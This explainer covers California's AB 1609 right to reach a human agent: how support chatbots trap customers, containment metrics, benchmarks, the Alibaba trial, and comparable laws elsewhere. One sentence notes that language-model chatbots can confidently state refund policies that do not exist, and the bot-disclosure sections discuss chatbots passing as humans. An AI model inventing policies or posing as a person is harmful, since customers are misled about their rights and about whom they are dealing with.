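# California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609)

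## Phone menus, chatbots and the rules California already had

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Right to Human Customer Service Act, Assembly Bill 1609 (AB 1609), on September 28, 2026. From January 1, 2027, when a California customer asks for a person, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must make a good faith effort to connect the customer to one within 15 minutes, or else give the customer an appointment within one business day. The law also forbids these companies to pass off a chatbot as a human. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, reproduces the full text.

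### How a request reaches a person

A customer whose new sofa is recorded as delivered but never arrived can phone the retailer or use the chat window on its website. The phone call leads to a phone menu, an automated system that routes callers by keypress or speech (known in the trade as interactive voice response, or IVR), and the chat window leads to a chatbot. Both systems have to identify the customer and her request. They usually identify her by her order number or the number she is calling from. To identify her request, the software typically sorts her words or keypresses into categories the company drew up beforehand, such as tracking an order or returning an item.

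The customer then gets an automated answer, which is enough for many requests. Someone who wants a delivery date at three in the morning gets it at once. According to *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for an April hearing, chatbots can handle large numbers of routine inquiries quickly, cheaply and around the clock. The missing sofa is a harder case because the record the software consults is wrong, so the automated answer will be that the sofa has arrived.

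The customer now needs a handoff, the transfer from the automated system to a person. The company decides when this happens. It may program the system to transfer her as soon as she asks, after several failed attempts to classify her request, or only for certain subjects, such as suspected fraud. It can put the option to speak to someone in the first menu or the fourth, or leave it out, so that callers have to guess the word that triggers a transfer. A good handoff passes on her order number and the record of the conversation so that she doesn't have to explain everything again.

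The handoff usually puts her in a queue. Software called an automatic call distributor holds the calls and sends each one to the next free agent with suitable training. ("Agent" here means a human, as it does in the law, although software companies now also use the word for AI systems.) Her wait depends on how many other people are asking for an agent, how long each conversation lasts and how many agents are on shift. The agent who answers looks at the account and either sends another sofa or puts her on hold to find a colleague who can.

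A customer may lose time in three places: in the automated system before she can ask for a person, in the queue, and on hold after an agent answers. Any rule about waiting times has to specify which of these periods count, and California's regulators have not all made the same choice.

### How chatbots trap people in loops

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the first documented chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. It matched patterns in what people typed and returned scripted replies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that it often got stuck in loops. The committee sorts today's chatbots by how they produce a reply, which is also a fairly good guide to how they fail.

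A menu-based chatbot shows buttons, and each click leads further down a decision tree towards a prepared answer. Customers get stuck when the tree has no branch for their problem. For example, if the company's records wrongly show an order as delivered and the chatbot has no option for that, the customer picks the closest one, lands on a tracking page, clicks "this did not help" and returns to the first menu. Phone menus work in much the same way, but the options are read aloud.

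Keyword chatbots, which the committee calls rule-based, let people type freely. They search each message for particular words and reply with a prepared answer. Our customer writes that her delivery never came, and the word "delivery" brings up the tracking link. She rephrases, but nearly any sensible description of her problem will contain "delivery" or "order", so she gets the link again.

A chatbot built on a language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, composes a new reply each time and can ask a clarifying question. It will probably identify the sofa problem correctly on the first try. Its loops have a different cause. The company may have given it no power to order a replacement and no means of transferring the chat, or may have instructed it to try several remedies before any transfer. The customer then receives one courteous paragraph after another, each freshly worded,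 and each leading back to the tracking link. This sort of loop is harder to recognize from the inside because no sentence ever repeats. Nor would a more capable model necessarily cure it, since what is missing is permission. (Language models bring a danger of their own as well: they can state a refund policy that does not exist, and do so with confidence.)

Being unable to get past a chatbot to a human, which the committee's analysis calls "chatbot purgatory", does most harm in urgent or sensitive matters such as disputed debts and healthcare, according to the analysis. AB 1609 defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses". This plainly covers chatbots built on language models but hardly fits those that only offer buttons to click. The distinction matters less because the duty to let customers ask for a person extends to phone menus and every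 other platform on which a covered company offers service.

### What the containment rate leaves out

Companies often judge an automated system by its containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person. Containment appeals to companies because no agent has to handle those contacts. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's June analysis of the bill, says that companies save money on staff while wasting customers' time.

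The trouble with the figure is that it counts endings and ignores outcomes. Suppose two retailers each receive 1,000 contacts in a day.

| | Retailer A | Retailer B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who reached an agent | 200 | 200 |
| Customers whose problem the automated system solved | 760 | 400 |
| Customers who gave up inside the automated system | 40 | 400 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 80% |

Both retailers can report a containment rate of 80%, but half of retailer B's "contained" customers left with their problem unsolved. These customers are hard to identify from the software's records, because a customer who gives up closes the chat window just as a satisfied one does. Retailer B can also raise its containment rate by making its service worse. If it moves the option to speak to an agent one menu deeper, and 50 of the 200 customers who used to get through now give up, the rate rises to 85%.

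The company can catch some of this by counting the customers who come back within a week about the same problem. It can also count abandoned calls, as some water companies in California already must. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's privately owned utilities, sets a target for the larger ones that no more than 5% of callers who try to reach a representative should hang up before they get one.

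Suppose that at each of the two retailers, all 200 customers who reached an agent had asked for one. Of those who gave up, 10 of the 40 at retailer A and 150 of the 400 at retailer B had also asked. Retailer A's abandonment rate is then 10 out of 210, just under 5%, and retailer B's is 150 out of 350, or 43%. This is a far better signal than the containment rate, but it omits the other 250 people who gave up at retailer B, who never found out how to ask for a person.

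### Laws against posing as a human

California legislators' first concern about bots was deception. Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001), from 2018, restricts the use of bots to communicate online with people in California. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, using a bot is unlawful if the user intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity, does so to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, and is trying to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Clear and conspicuous disclosure is a complete defense.

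Each of those conditions can exclude an ordinary support bot from the law. A retailer that gives its chatbot a human first name may have no provable intent to deceive. A conversation about a missing sofa is not an attempt to make a sale. The statute also defines a bot as an automated online account, which fits a fake social media profile much better than a voice on a phone line. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew particular attention to the intent requirement. SB 1001 predates generative AI, and the committee saw a potential for newer chatbots to deceive people whether or not the company intends it.

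A separate rule in the Public Utilities Code requires a natural voice to introduce a prerecorded message from an automatic dialing machine, and to say so if the recorded voice is artificial. The rule applies only to calls that a machine places, so it doesn't cover customers who call a company and reach a machine.

Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which Newsom signed in October 2025, dropped the test of intent. It covers companion chatbots, AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would take such a chatbot for a human, its operator must give clear notice that it is not one. The statute, as reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), expressly excludes any bot that a business uses only for customer service, technical assistance or a few other work purposes. The drafters of AB 1609 evidently worked from SB 243.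 They reused the first half of its definition word for word, kept the reasonable-person test and placed their chapter directly after SB 243's in the Business and Professions Code.

Another 2025 bill, AB 410, would have required bots to identify themselves. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill, so it never reached a vote of the full Senate.

Even if AB 410 had passed, the customer with the missing sofa would have learned only that she was talking to a chatbot, which might still have had no way to transfer her to a person. California's general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices already applied to customer support, but it doesn't limit waiting times or require companies to provide a human agent.

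### Industries that already had to answer

Customers in a few industries were better off, most recently in food delivery. The California Legislature's *AB-578 Food delivery platforms* (2025), signed a week before SB 243, requires delivery platforms to give customers a clear and conspicuous way to contact a natural person. A platform may use an automated system first, but if that system cannot deal with the customer's concern, the platform must make sure that the customer can "promptly" connect with a person. The statute does not specify a number of minutes, or whether the customer or the platform decides that the automated system has failed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 578, went on to chair the Assembly committee hearing on AB 1609. Uber, which runs one of the platforms, supported AB 578 when it came before the Senate Judiciary Committee.

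The CPUC's *General Order 133-D* (2016) requires telephone companies to answer 80% of calls about bills, repairs and other inquiries within 60 seconds. Their phone menus must include a way to speak to a live agent, "preferably in the first set of options". The company may start counting the 60 seconds when the caller has finished with the menu, so a call with four minutes of pressing keys and then 50 seconds in the queue still meets the standard. The order sets no limit on the wait for the other 20% of calls. The standard covers only traditional telephone service, not mobile or internet telephony, and applies only to companies of a certain size and to smaller ones with a duty to serve everyone in their area.

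That last limit is about to change. The CPUC adopted a successor order in September 2025, and according to CPUC's *General Order 133-E Background* it takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as AB 1609. The new order extends the answer-time standard to internet telephony at a fixed address. It keeps the target of 80% within 60 seconds, but a call no longer counts against the company if the caller accepts a callback and a representative responds within 24 hours. Fines under the formula in CPUC's *General Order 133-E* are small. A company with a million lines that missed the standard for a whole 30-day month would owe about $41,000.

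The water rule is stricter than the telephone rule in some respects. At the larger water companies with automatic call distributors, the CPUC wants 80% of callers to reach a representative within 30 seconds of asking for one during business hours. The count starts at the request, as it does for the 15 minutes in AB 1609, so a company can't meet the standard by combining a short queue with a long menu, unless the menu keeps callers from asking at all. AB 1609 exempts telephone and water services that comply with these CPUC orders.

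Health insurance has its own limits on phone waits. UnitedHealthcare's *California timely access to care*, a notice to members, lists a maximum wait of ten minutes during business hours for a representative who can competently answer a member's questions. Justia's *California Code of Regulations* lists a maximum wait of 30 minutes, at any hour, for telephone triage, in which a caller describes symptoms and learns how urgently to seek care.

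The 15-minute limit in AB 1609 looks lenient to companies next to most of these figures. But the older limits applied only to particular industries, and California had no general rule for other businesses. A furniture retailer could keep the customer with the missing sofa waiting all afternoon, or give her no way to reach a person, without breaking any of those limits.

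## AI in customer support from 2023 to 2026: what companies tried and what studies found

The case for AB 1609 rests on the claims that automated support leaves customers stuck and that customers would rather talk to a person. There is strong evidence that customers prefer a person, though some of the surveys that legislators relied on are weaker than they look. How often customers get stuck is harder to determine, and depends on what the software can do, what the company lets it do, and how long customers wait for a person.

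Few customers used chatbots at the start of this period. Gartner (2023), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023 and found that only 8% had used one in their most recent contact with customer service. A quarter of those said they would use the same chatbot again, but that was only about ten people.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank change course

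In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, announced that its new AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that they finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents (announcement reproduced in FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*).

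The fall in repeat inquiries is the most informative of these figures, because a customer with an unsolved problem will often contact the company again. Klarna had reason to present the assistant favorably, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna now wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. According to CX Dive, it began a pilot to recruit students, professionals and entrepreneurs to answer customers from home, partly to replace the thousands of workers it used through outside contractors.

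Klarna kept its AI assistant but promised that any customer who asked could reach a person, which is roughly what AB 1609 will require of large companies. In May 2025, the assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month, and Klarna still wasn't replacing most employees who left. That November, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive.

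Commonwealth Bank of Australia also reversed itself, but did so because it had misjudged how many people it needed. In July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. ITPro reported that the Finance Sector Union disputed this and complained to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

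In August the bank kept the jobs and apologized. A spokesperson told Information Age that the original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank also conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), a summary of a newspaper report. This does not establish that the voice bot served callers badly, because a bot can answer thousands of calls while the total grows for other reasons. But the bank had counted on savings it had not yet achieved, and if it had cut the jobs, callers who needed a person would have waited longer.

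### Better results in 2026

The challenger bank Lunar reported more positive results in June 2026. Its technology chief, Rolf Njor Jensen, said that 80% of customer sessions ended without involving a person, and that 70% of those received the top satisfaction score, a higher share than when people answered everything. Andersen (2026) reported the figures, which come from the bank's own measurements, in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* for the Swedish business site Realtid. The 80% is a containment rate, so it could include many customers who gave up. The ratings make that less likely, although dissatisfied customers may leave without rating the chat.

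L'Oréal has also given AI to its customer service advisers. To issue a discount code, they used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes, and now they type a request. Case handling time fell by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). If that held for every case, the same advisers could handle nearly three times as many, and customers would still reach a person, but sooner.

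### How capable the software is

A company's results depend on both the software's ability and how the company has set it up. Benchmarks come closer to measuring ability alone. Sierra, a company that builds AI support systems, launched the best-known benchmark for customer support, tau-bench, in June 2024. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as changing an order or booking a flight. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, explains that the system under test has to work out the request in conversation, follow the company's policy and use software tools to carry it out. In the telecom tasks, it also has to talk the customer through fixing a phone.

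Text systems have become good at this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the top published score on the retail tasks in August 2026, at 91.9%, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), which covers 44 models.

Sierra made the benchmark harder in early 2026 with *τ³-Bench*, which includes banking tasks that require the system to search 698 internal documents before it acts. When a customer disputes a payment, for example, the system may have to find the policy that applies, then block the card, file the dispute and provisionally refund the money, in the right order. By design, some of the tools it needs appear only in the documents, according to *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the accompanying paper. The score depends on whether the bank's simulated records end up correct, not on the quality of the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best model tested, completed about 25% of the tasks,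 and 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed.

AI systems also struggled with phone calls. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested voice systems on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks in live speech. A text system using GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks. Voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51% with clean audio, and 26 to 38% when callers had accents, interrupted and phoned from noisy places. Many calls went wrong at the start because the system misheard a letter in a name or email address and couldn't verify the caller.

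GPT-5.2 has had stronger successors, so a company can buy a model in December 2026 that performs at least as well as these scores. By June, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had scored 72.9% on 𝜏³-Bench, the highest of four results that LLM Stats (2026) lists, though that score isn't comparable with the 25% on the banking tasks alone.

According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys. Sierra has since corrected many tasks. The simulated customers are another weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) ran 165 of the airline and retail tasks with real people and with models playing the customer, and found that the two behaved differently.

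A bigger problem with using these scores to predict real service is that a retailer may give its chatbot far fewer powers than a human agent has. Tau-bench gives the system tools to change an order, which the chatbot in the missing-sofa example lacked. A score of 92% therefore indicates what a retailer's chatbot could do if it had a human agent's powers.

### A randomized trial at Alibaba

Much better evidence about real customers comes from a field experiment that the Chinese company Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its online marketplace. Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. The 345 workers in the control group answered every customer themselves. The other 302 supervised an AI system that took standardized requests, and they answered the rest themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 680,676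 chats, of which 5.8% were standardized requests suitable for the AI.

On those requests, chats became 16.8% shorter, and the average customer rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within seven days about the same issue didn't change significantly, so the service seems to have solved their problems about as often.

The AI finished 35% of its chats alone, and a worker took over the rest. Sometimes a monitoring algorithm had flagged a request the AI couldn't handle or a customer who was getting frustrated, and sometimes the worker stepped in unprompted. Wang and colleagues compared each kind of chat with similar ones that control workers had handled from start to finish.

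| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |
| Algorithm flagged a request beyond the AI | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
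| Algorithm flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |

Chats that the AI finished alone took about a third as long as chats with a human, and the customers contacted support again no more often. But they rated the service more than half a point lower. If customers in every group were equally likely to leave a rating, these chats account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to how the AI communicated, though some of these customers may simply have wanted a person.

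The frustrated customers come closest to being stuck. Their handoffs tended to come late in the chat, and the workers who took over replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and looked less actively for a solution than in other handoffs. Pay may be part of the reason, since workers earned no quality bonus on this type of request. The table probably exaggerates the harm. The comparison chats were similar in customer, worker and issue, but they weren't chosen for having an angry customer, and some of the angry customers would have been angry even if a person had helped them from the start.

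Early handoffs went better than late ones in the experiment, where the algorithm or the worker decided when to make them. AB 1609 lets customers trigger the handoff themselves, and they are usually the first to know that a conversation isn't helping.

Customers whom the AI never served benefited slightly. Workers who supervised an AI finished their other chats 1.8% faster, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. These workers switched between conversations less and gave each customer more attention. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, similarly found with a mathematical model that when a chatbot handles some requests, a company may do best to keep its staff and improve service by letting them spend longer on each customer.

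The experiment has limits. Customers rated only 17% of chats, the AI dates from 2024, and Alibaba let it attempt only a small, easy part of the work. A current system would probably need fewer handoffs, but it's less clear that customers would like it better.

### Why people avoid chatbots that would save them time

For *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), Kagan, Dada and Hathaway had already surveyed 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. Over three-quarters of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with 24 to 33% of those who dealt with a person. But chatbots had solved only 34 to 42% of the problems, while people had solved 79 to 87%. Average satisfaction was 2.2 out of 5 for chatbots and 3.1 for people. The respondents chose whether to contact a chatbot or a person and reported from memory, so the gap in problems solved may partly reflect things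 other than ability.

The researchers then ran experiments in which participants had to sit through some of the waits they chose. Participants could queue for a live agent who would certainly solve the problem, or use a chatbot that had no queue but might fail and send them to wait for an agent. In a typical choice, every stage took 20 seconds, so the live agent option took 40 seconds, 20 in the queue and 20 in conversation. A chatbot that succeeded three times out of four took 30 seconds on average, because it took 20 seconds and had a one-in-four chance of adding another 40.

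When the chatbot was faster on average, the share of participants who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than average time alone would predict. Most of this reluctance remained when the researchers presented the options as two unnamed waiting processes, with no mention of chatbots or live agents. People disliked the uncertainty, and they disliked being transferred even when they knew in advance how long everything would take. Kagan and colleagues use the term "gatekeeper aversion" for this reluctance to start with a helper who may fail and send the customer to someone else.

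The label "chatbot" mattered much less. In a preliminary test, 100 people chose between two processes that were identical except that one began with a live agent and the other with a chatbot, and they split 49 to 51. People showed a dislike of algorithms only when the chatbot was also the riskier option, and mainly when the waits were longer. This dislike became somewhat stronger when research assistants played the live agents in real chats. The results suggest that disclosing a chatbot, as AB 1609 requires, will not by itself drive many customers away. But nobody in the experiment had a real problem to resolve, and *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the published version of the study, reports that people used the chatbot less when more was at stake.

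More participants chose the chatbot when they were shown the average total wait for each option. More also chose it when it told them if it couldn't help, at least when waits were short. Participants were also more willing to try it when the wait was shorter if it failed. In a separate survey, Dada and colleagues found that customers prefer a "warm" transfer, in which the first agent explains the problem to the next one, even if it takes longer.

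### When a chatbot beats the queue

A good chatbot can spare a customer a long wait, and even a mediocre one can save time on average. Suppose a customer waits *q* minutes for a person and talks to them for *s* minutes, so going straight to a person takes *q + s* minutes. The chatbot takes *b* minutes and solves the problem with probability *p*. If it fails, the customer joins the same queue. Starting with the chatbot then takes *b* + (1 − *p*)(*q + s*) minutes on average, which is less than going straight to a person whenever *p* is greater than *b*/(*q + s*).

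If a chatbot takes 4 minutes, an agent takes 6 and the queue for the agent is 15 minutes, trying the chatbot first saves time on average when it solves more than 4/21 of problems, or 19%. With a 2-minute queue, it has to solve more than half. The chatbots in Kagan and colleagues' survey solved more than 19% of problems, but not more than half.

All this assumes that the chatbot hands the customer over to a person when it fails. A customer who can't leave the chatbot may lose far more than 4 minutes, so the argument for good AI support also supports an easy way out of it. Nor does it justify making everyone start with a chatbot, since the customer with the missing sofa may already know that the software can't solve her problem.

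### How a company can profit when customers give up

Dukes (a marketing professor at the University of Southern California) and Zhu (at the University of Minnesota) explain why some companies don't provide that way out unless a law requires it, even though being stuck makes customers unhappy. Their explanation predates today's chatbots and is about call centers with two levels of human staff.

Dukes (2016), in *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management*, asked how a company should organize its complaint staff to pay out as little as possible while still honoring legitimate complaints. Dukes's answer was to limit what the first agent can give. Customers who want more must take their complaint to a manager, which is slow and annoying, so some will decide not to bother.

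An example with invented numbers shows how this saves money. Suppose 1,000 customers have valid claims, 600 of them for $40 each and 400 for $100 each. If the first agent can pay every claim in full, the company pays $64,000.

Now suppose that the first agent can offer only $20, and that reaching a manager takes effort that each customer values at $30. A customer who lost $40 could get another $20 from the manager, but that is less than the value of her effort, so she accepts the first $20 and gives up. A customer who lost $100 could get another $80, so he persists and receives the full amount. The company pays $12,000 to the first group and $40,000 to the second, and saves $12,000. The customers lose $24,000, twice what the company saves, because those who gave up are $12,000 short and those who persisted put in effort they value at $12,000.

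Tiered customer service also has a legitimate use, because it discourages people with false claims. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, account for both effects and conclude that a company can be more profitable with tiers than without them. This shows that the incentive can exist, but not how many companies act on it.

The researchers found this structure in practice. From 2015 they studied customer service at over a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, and most had at least two levels of agents, according to *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019). At an Indian call center for a seller of language courses, first-level agents could not refund anything. If callers insisted, the agents told them to phone the American headquarters during business hours. Companies with few competitors risk the least by doing this, because annoyed customers have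 nowhere else to go. The burden may also be uneven, since some surveys suggest that women, African Americans and Latinos have more trouble with customer service and so would give up sooner.

A chatbot that can't issue refunds does the same job as a first-level agent for less money. In the example, if a law meant that reaching someone who can issue a refund took $10 worth of effort instead of $30, the 600 customers who used to give up would all persist, and the company would save nothing. AB 1609 makes it quicker to reach a person, but its definition of a customer service agent doesn't require the authority to approve refunds. A company could connect every caller within 15 minutes to someone with no more authority than the chatbot.

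### The surveys that legislators relied on

The committees that considered AB 1609 relied mostly on opinion surveys. One, from a white paper by the polling company Ipsos, found that 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human, 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem, 77% found chatbots frustrating, and 35% thought chatbots solved their problems effectively.

It isn't clear how old these numbers are. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dates the paper to 2024 in the text but to April 2025 in a footnote, and the web address in that footnote contains "2023-09". The date matters because people who answered in 2023 were more likely to have a keyword chatbot in mind. Still, the 35% is close to what Kagan and colleagues' respondents reported about their own recent contacts.

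The Senate Judiciary Committee cited a finding by the polling organization Data for Progress that 70% of Americans are frustrated by automated phone systems that replace live representatives. Because the finding is about phone systems, it supports the law's phone provisions more strongly than its chatbot provisions.

The committee's analysis also quotes a poll of 594 consumers that an executive's company conducted and the executive described in Forbes in August 2024. In it, 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Of that 81%, 12% would wait more than five minutes and another 16% would wait 11 minutes or more. So only about 23% of all respondents would wait longer than five minutes, and 13% would wait at least 11. Most respondents wanted a person soon, and many of them might prefer a decent chatbot to the 15-minute wait that AB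 1609 allows.

Gartner (2026) ran a larger and more recent survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Only 27% were willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience, so a company that traps customers in a poor chatbot may find that they refuse to use a good one later.

People in these surveys say they prefer a person. The ratings on Taobao and the choices in the waiting experiments suggest the same preference, so it is hard to dismiss as a habit of complaining to pollsters. The surveys cannot show how often today's chatbots leave a problem unsolved, and the committees cited no measurement of this.

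### Support jobs

Some predictions about jobs are more confident than the evidence supports. The Senate committee quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in July 2025 that customer support jobs would be "totally, totally gone" and that AI support already made no mistakes. The early 2026 benchmark results show that the software still made mistakes.

The Assembly committee cited a 2025 Microsoft paper, *Working with AI: Measuring the Applicability of Generative AI to Occupations*, as evidence that customer service is among the jobs most likely to be automated. The title describes a narrower measure, how applicable AI is to a job. AI can apply to most of a job whether it replaces the worker, as Commonwealth Bank intended, or helps the worker, as at L'Oréal.

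Klarna's figure of 853 "full-time agents" measures work done, not people dismissed, although the company did lay off workers and pause hiring in 2024. Since then it has reduced its staff mostly by leaving vacancies unfilled. These cuts are easy to miss because they produce no redundancy notices for a union to challenge.

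## Other laws and bills that promise a human agent, 2024 to 2026

AB 1609 followed two years of other attempts to guarantee customers a human agent. The federal government announced rules in 2024, two US senators introduced a bill in 2025, and Spain passed a law in December 2025. New York City proposed a rule three weeks after Newsom signed AB 1609. Depending on the measure, a customer would get a button to reach an agent, a transfer to a US-based agent, an agent within three minutes, or possibly just an email address.

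### A single button

In August 2024 President Joe Biden's administration launched a campaign against hold times, paperwork and other everyday hassles. The White House argued in *Biden-Harris Administration Launches New Effort to Crack Down on Everyday Headaches* (2024) that companies often make refunds tedious on purpose so that customers give up, which is the incentive Dukes and Zhu modeled. The administration called the mazes of menus and recordings that keep callers from a person "doom loops".

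The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates banks and other financial companies, planned to begin work on a rule requiring them to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button. The Federal Communications Commission planned to open an inquiry into a similar requirement for phone, broadband and cable companies. Health insurers were only asked to make their agents easier to reach. The CFPB also planned rules or guidance on bank chatbots, including when it is unlawful to let customers believe they are talking to a human.

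None of these measures limited how long callers could wait for a person. The administration cited a survey in which the top complaint was having to sit through long messages before reaching a person, and a single button would help with that. But pressing the button would only put callers in the queue, so a bank could have obeyed the rule while they waited an hour. The customer with the missing sofa would have gained nothing, because neither agency regulates furniture retailers.

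The administration had also promised only to start work. An agency has to propose a rule, take comments and issue a final version before the rule binds anyone, and Biden left office five months after making that promise. In June 2026 the California Senate Judiciary Committee described federal efforts on the problem as unsuccessful so far.

### A transfer to the United States

On July 29, 2025, Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the next federal bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which was at least as much about jobs as about service. *US Senators Propose Bill to Mandate the Right to Human Customer Service* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the senators hoped to protect about three million call center workers. Gallego's office published a statement of strong support from the Communications Workers of America, whose District 9 later sponsored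 AB 1609.

The first half of the U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* would penalize employers that move call center work abroad, and the second half sets out what customers may demand. An agent outside the country would have to disclose their location at the start of each conversation. A company that uses AI would have to disclose that at the start too, even if nobody could mistake the system for a human. In both cases, the customer could ask for a person in the United States, and the company would have to make the transfer "immediately". With an AI system, saying a word such as "agent" should be enough to request the transfer where possible.

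It is unclear what "immediately" would mean in practice, because the bill doesn't mention queues, opening hours or appointments. If a transfer into a queue counts as immediate, the customer may still wait an hour. If it doesn't, even a well-staffed company would break the law on a busy morning. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have a year to settle such details in regulations.

The bill would apply to businesses of any size, but customers would have a right to a transfer only if the company uses AI or has agents abroad. A company with American agents and an old keypress menu would probably have no obligations to its callers, because the bill defines AI as a system that infers how to respond, and a keypress menu only follows instructions. The FTC would enforce these requirements within its existing jurisdiction, which excludes banks and airlines.

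Companies would have to certify to the FTC each year whether they had complied, and the FTC could penalize violations as unfair or deceptive practices. A separate fine of up to $10,000 a day would apply to employers that send call center work abroad without giving the Labor Department 120 days' notice.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and is still there, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025). Unless Congress passes it first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after AB 1609 takes effect.

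### Spain's three minutes

Spain's Law 10/2025, of December 26, 2025, goes furthest. It forbids companies to use answering machines or similar systems as their only form of customer service. BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), the text in the official state gazette, requires phone menus to offer a person among their main options and chatbots to let customers ask for one at any point in the conversation.

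The time limit is strict but badly worded. Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person, "de media" (on average), in under three minutes from the request. This could limit either the average wait across that 95% or each wait within it. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person, and 60 wait one minute, 35 wait five minutes and five wait half an hour. The company passes under the first reading, because the 95 shortest waits average about two and a half minutes. It fails badly under the second, because only 60 customers got through within three minutes. *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, adopts the second, stricter reading. It also treats the limit as a rule for phone calls, although the article covers electronic requests too.

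Companies must also answer 95% of incoming calls in under three minutes, and a recording counts as an answer only if the caller can explain the problem and ask for a person. Most callers should be able to ask within three minutes and reach someone within another three. California's telephone companies, by contrast, may start timing the wait once the caller has finished with the menu, however long that took.

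Customers who are unhappy with the agent can ask for a supervisor or a quality department during the same call. If the company can't transfer them within three minutes, it may call back the same working day. This can help Spanish customers whose agent has no more authority than the chatbot, if the supervisor has more. Companies also may not end a call because the wait is too long, and they must give priority to callers who are 65 or older or have a disability.

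Spain's law covers many more companies than AB 1609 does, including much smaller ones. Suppliers of water, gas, electricity, passenger transport and postal services have to comply whatever their size. Phone companies and banks are subject first to the rules of their own industries. Any other company that sells mainly to consumers has to comply if it meets any one of three tests, alone or as part of a group: at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual revenue, or more than €43 million on its balance sheet.

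The company bears the burden of proving that it complied. Companies outside the financial sector must also measure their service and have an accredited auditor check the measurements every year. National and regional authorities punish breaches as consumer protection offenses under existing consumer law.

The law came into force on December 28, 2025. According to KPMG (2026), companies have 12 months to adapt, until December 28, 2026. The law's preamble mentions six months, but a preamble does not set deadlines.

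In 2024, the research firm Gartner predicted that a right to talk to a human would become EU law by 2028. CX Today's *President Biden Announces New Customer Service Actions, Targets Subscriptions and ‘Doom Loops’* compared Biden's single button to that prediction. EU customers already have a narrower right when they buy financial services at a distance. Under Directive 2023/2673, someone dealing with an online tool such as a chatbot can ask for a person before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The directive has applied since June 2026 and doesn't limit how long the customer can be made to wait for that person.

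### New York City's rule against doom loops

On October 20, 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration proposed a rule on automated customer service in New York City, which it called the first of its kind in the country, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. The rule would apply to any company doing business in the city and to any customer service system in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating. Such systems include phone menus as well as chatbots, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

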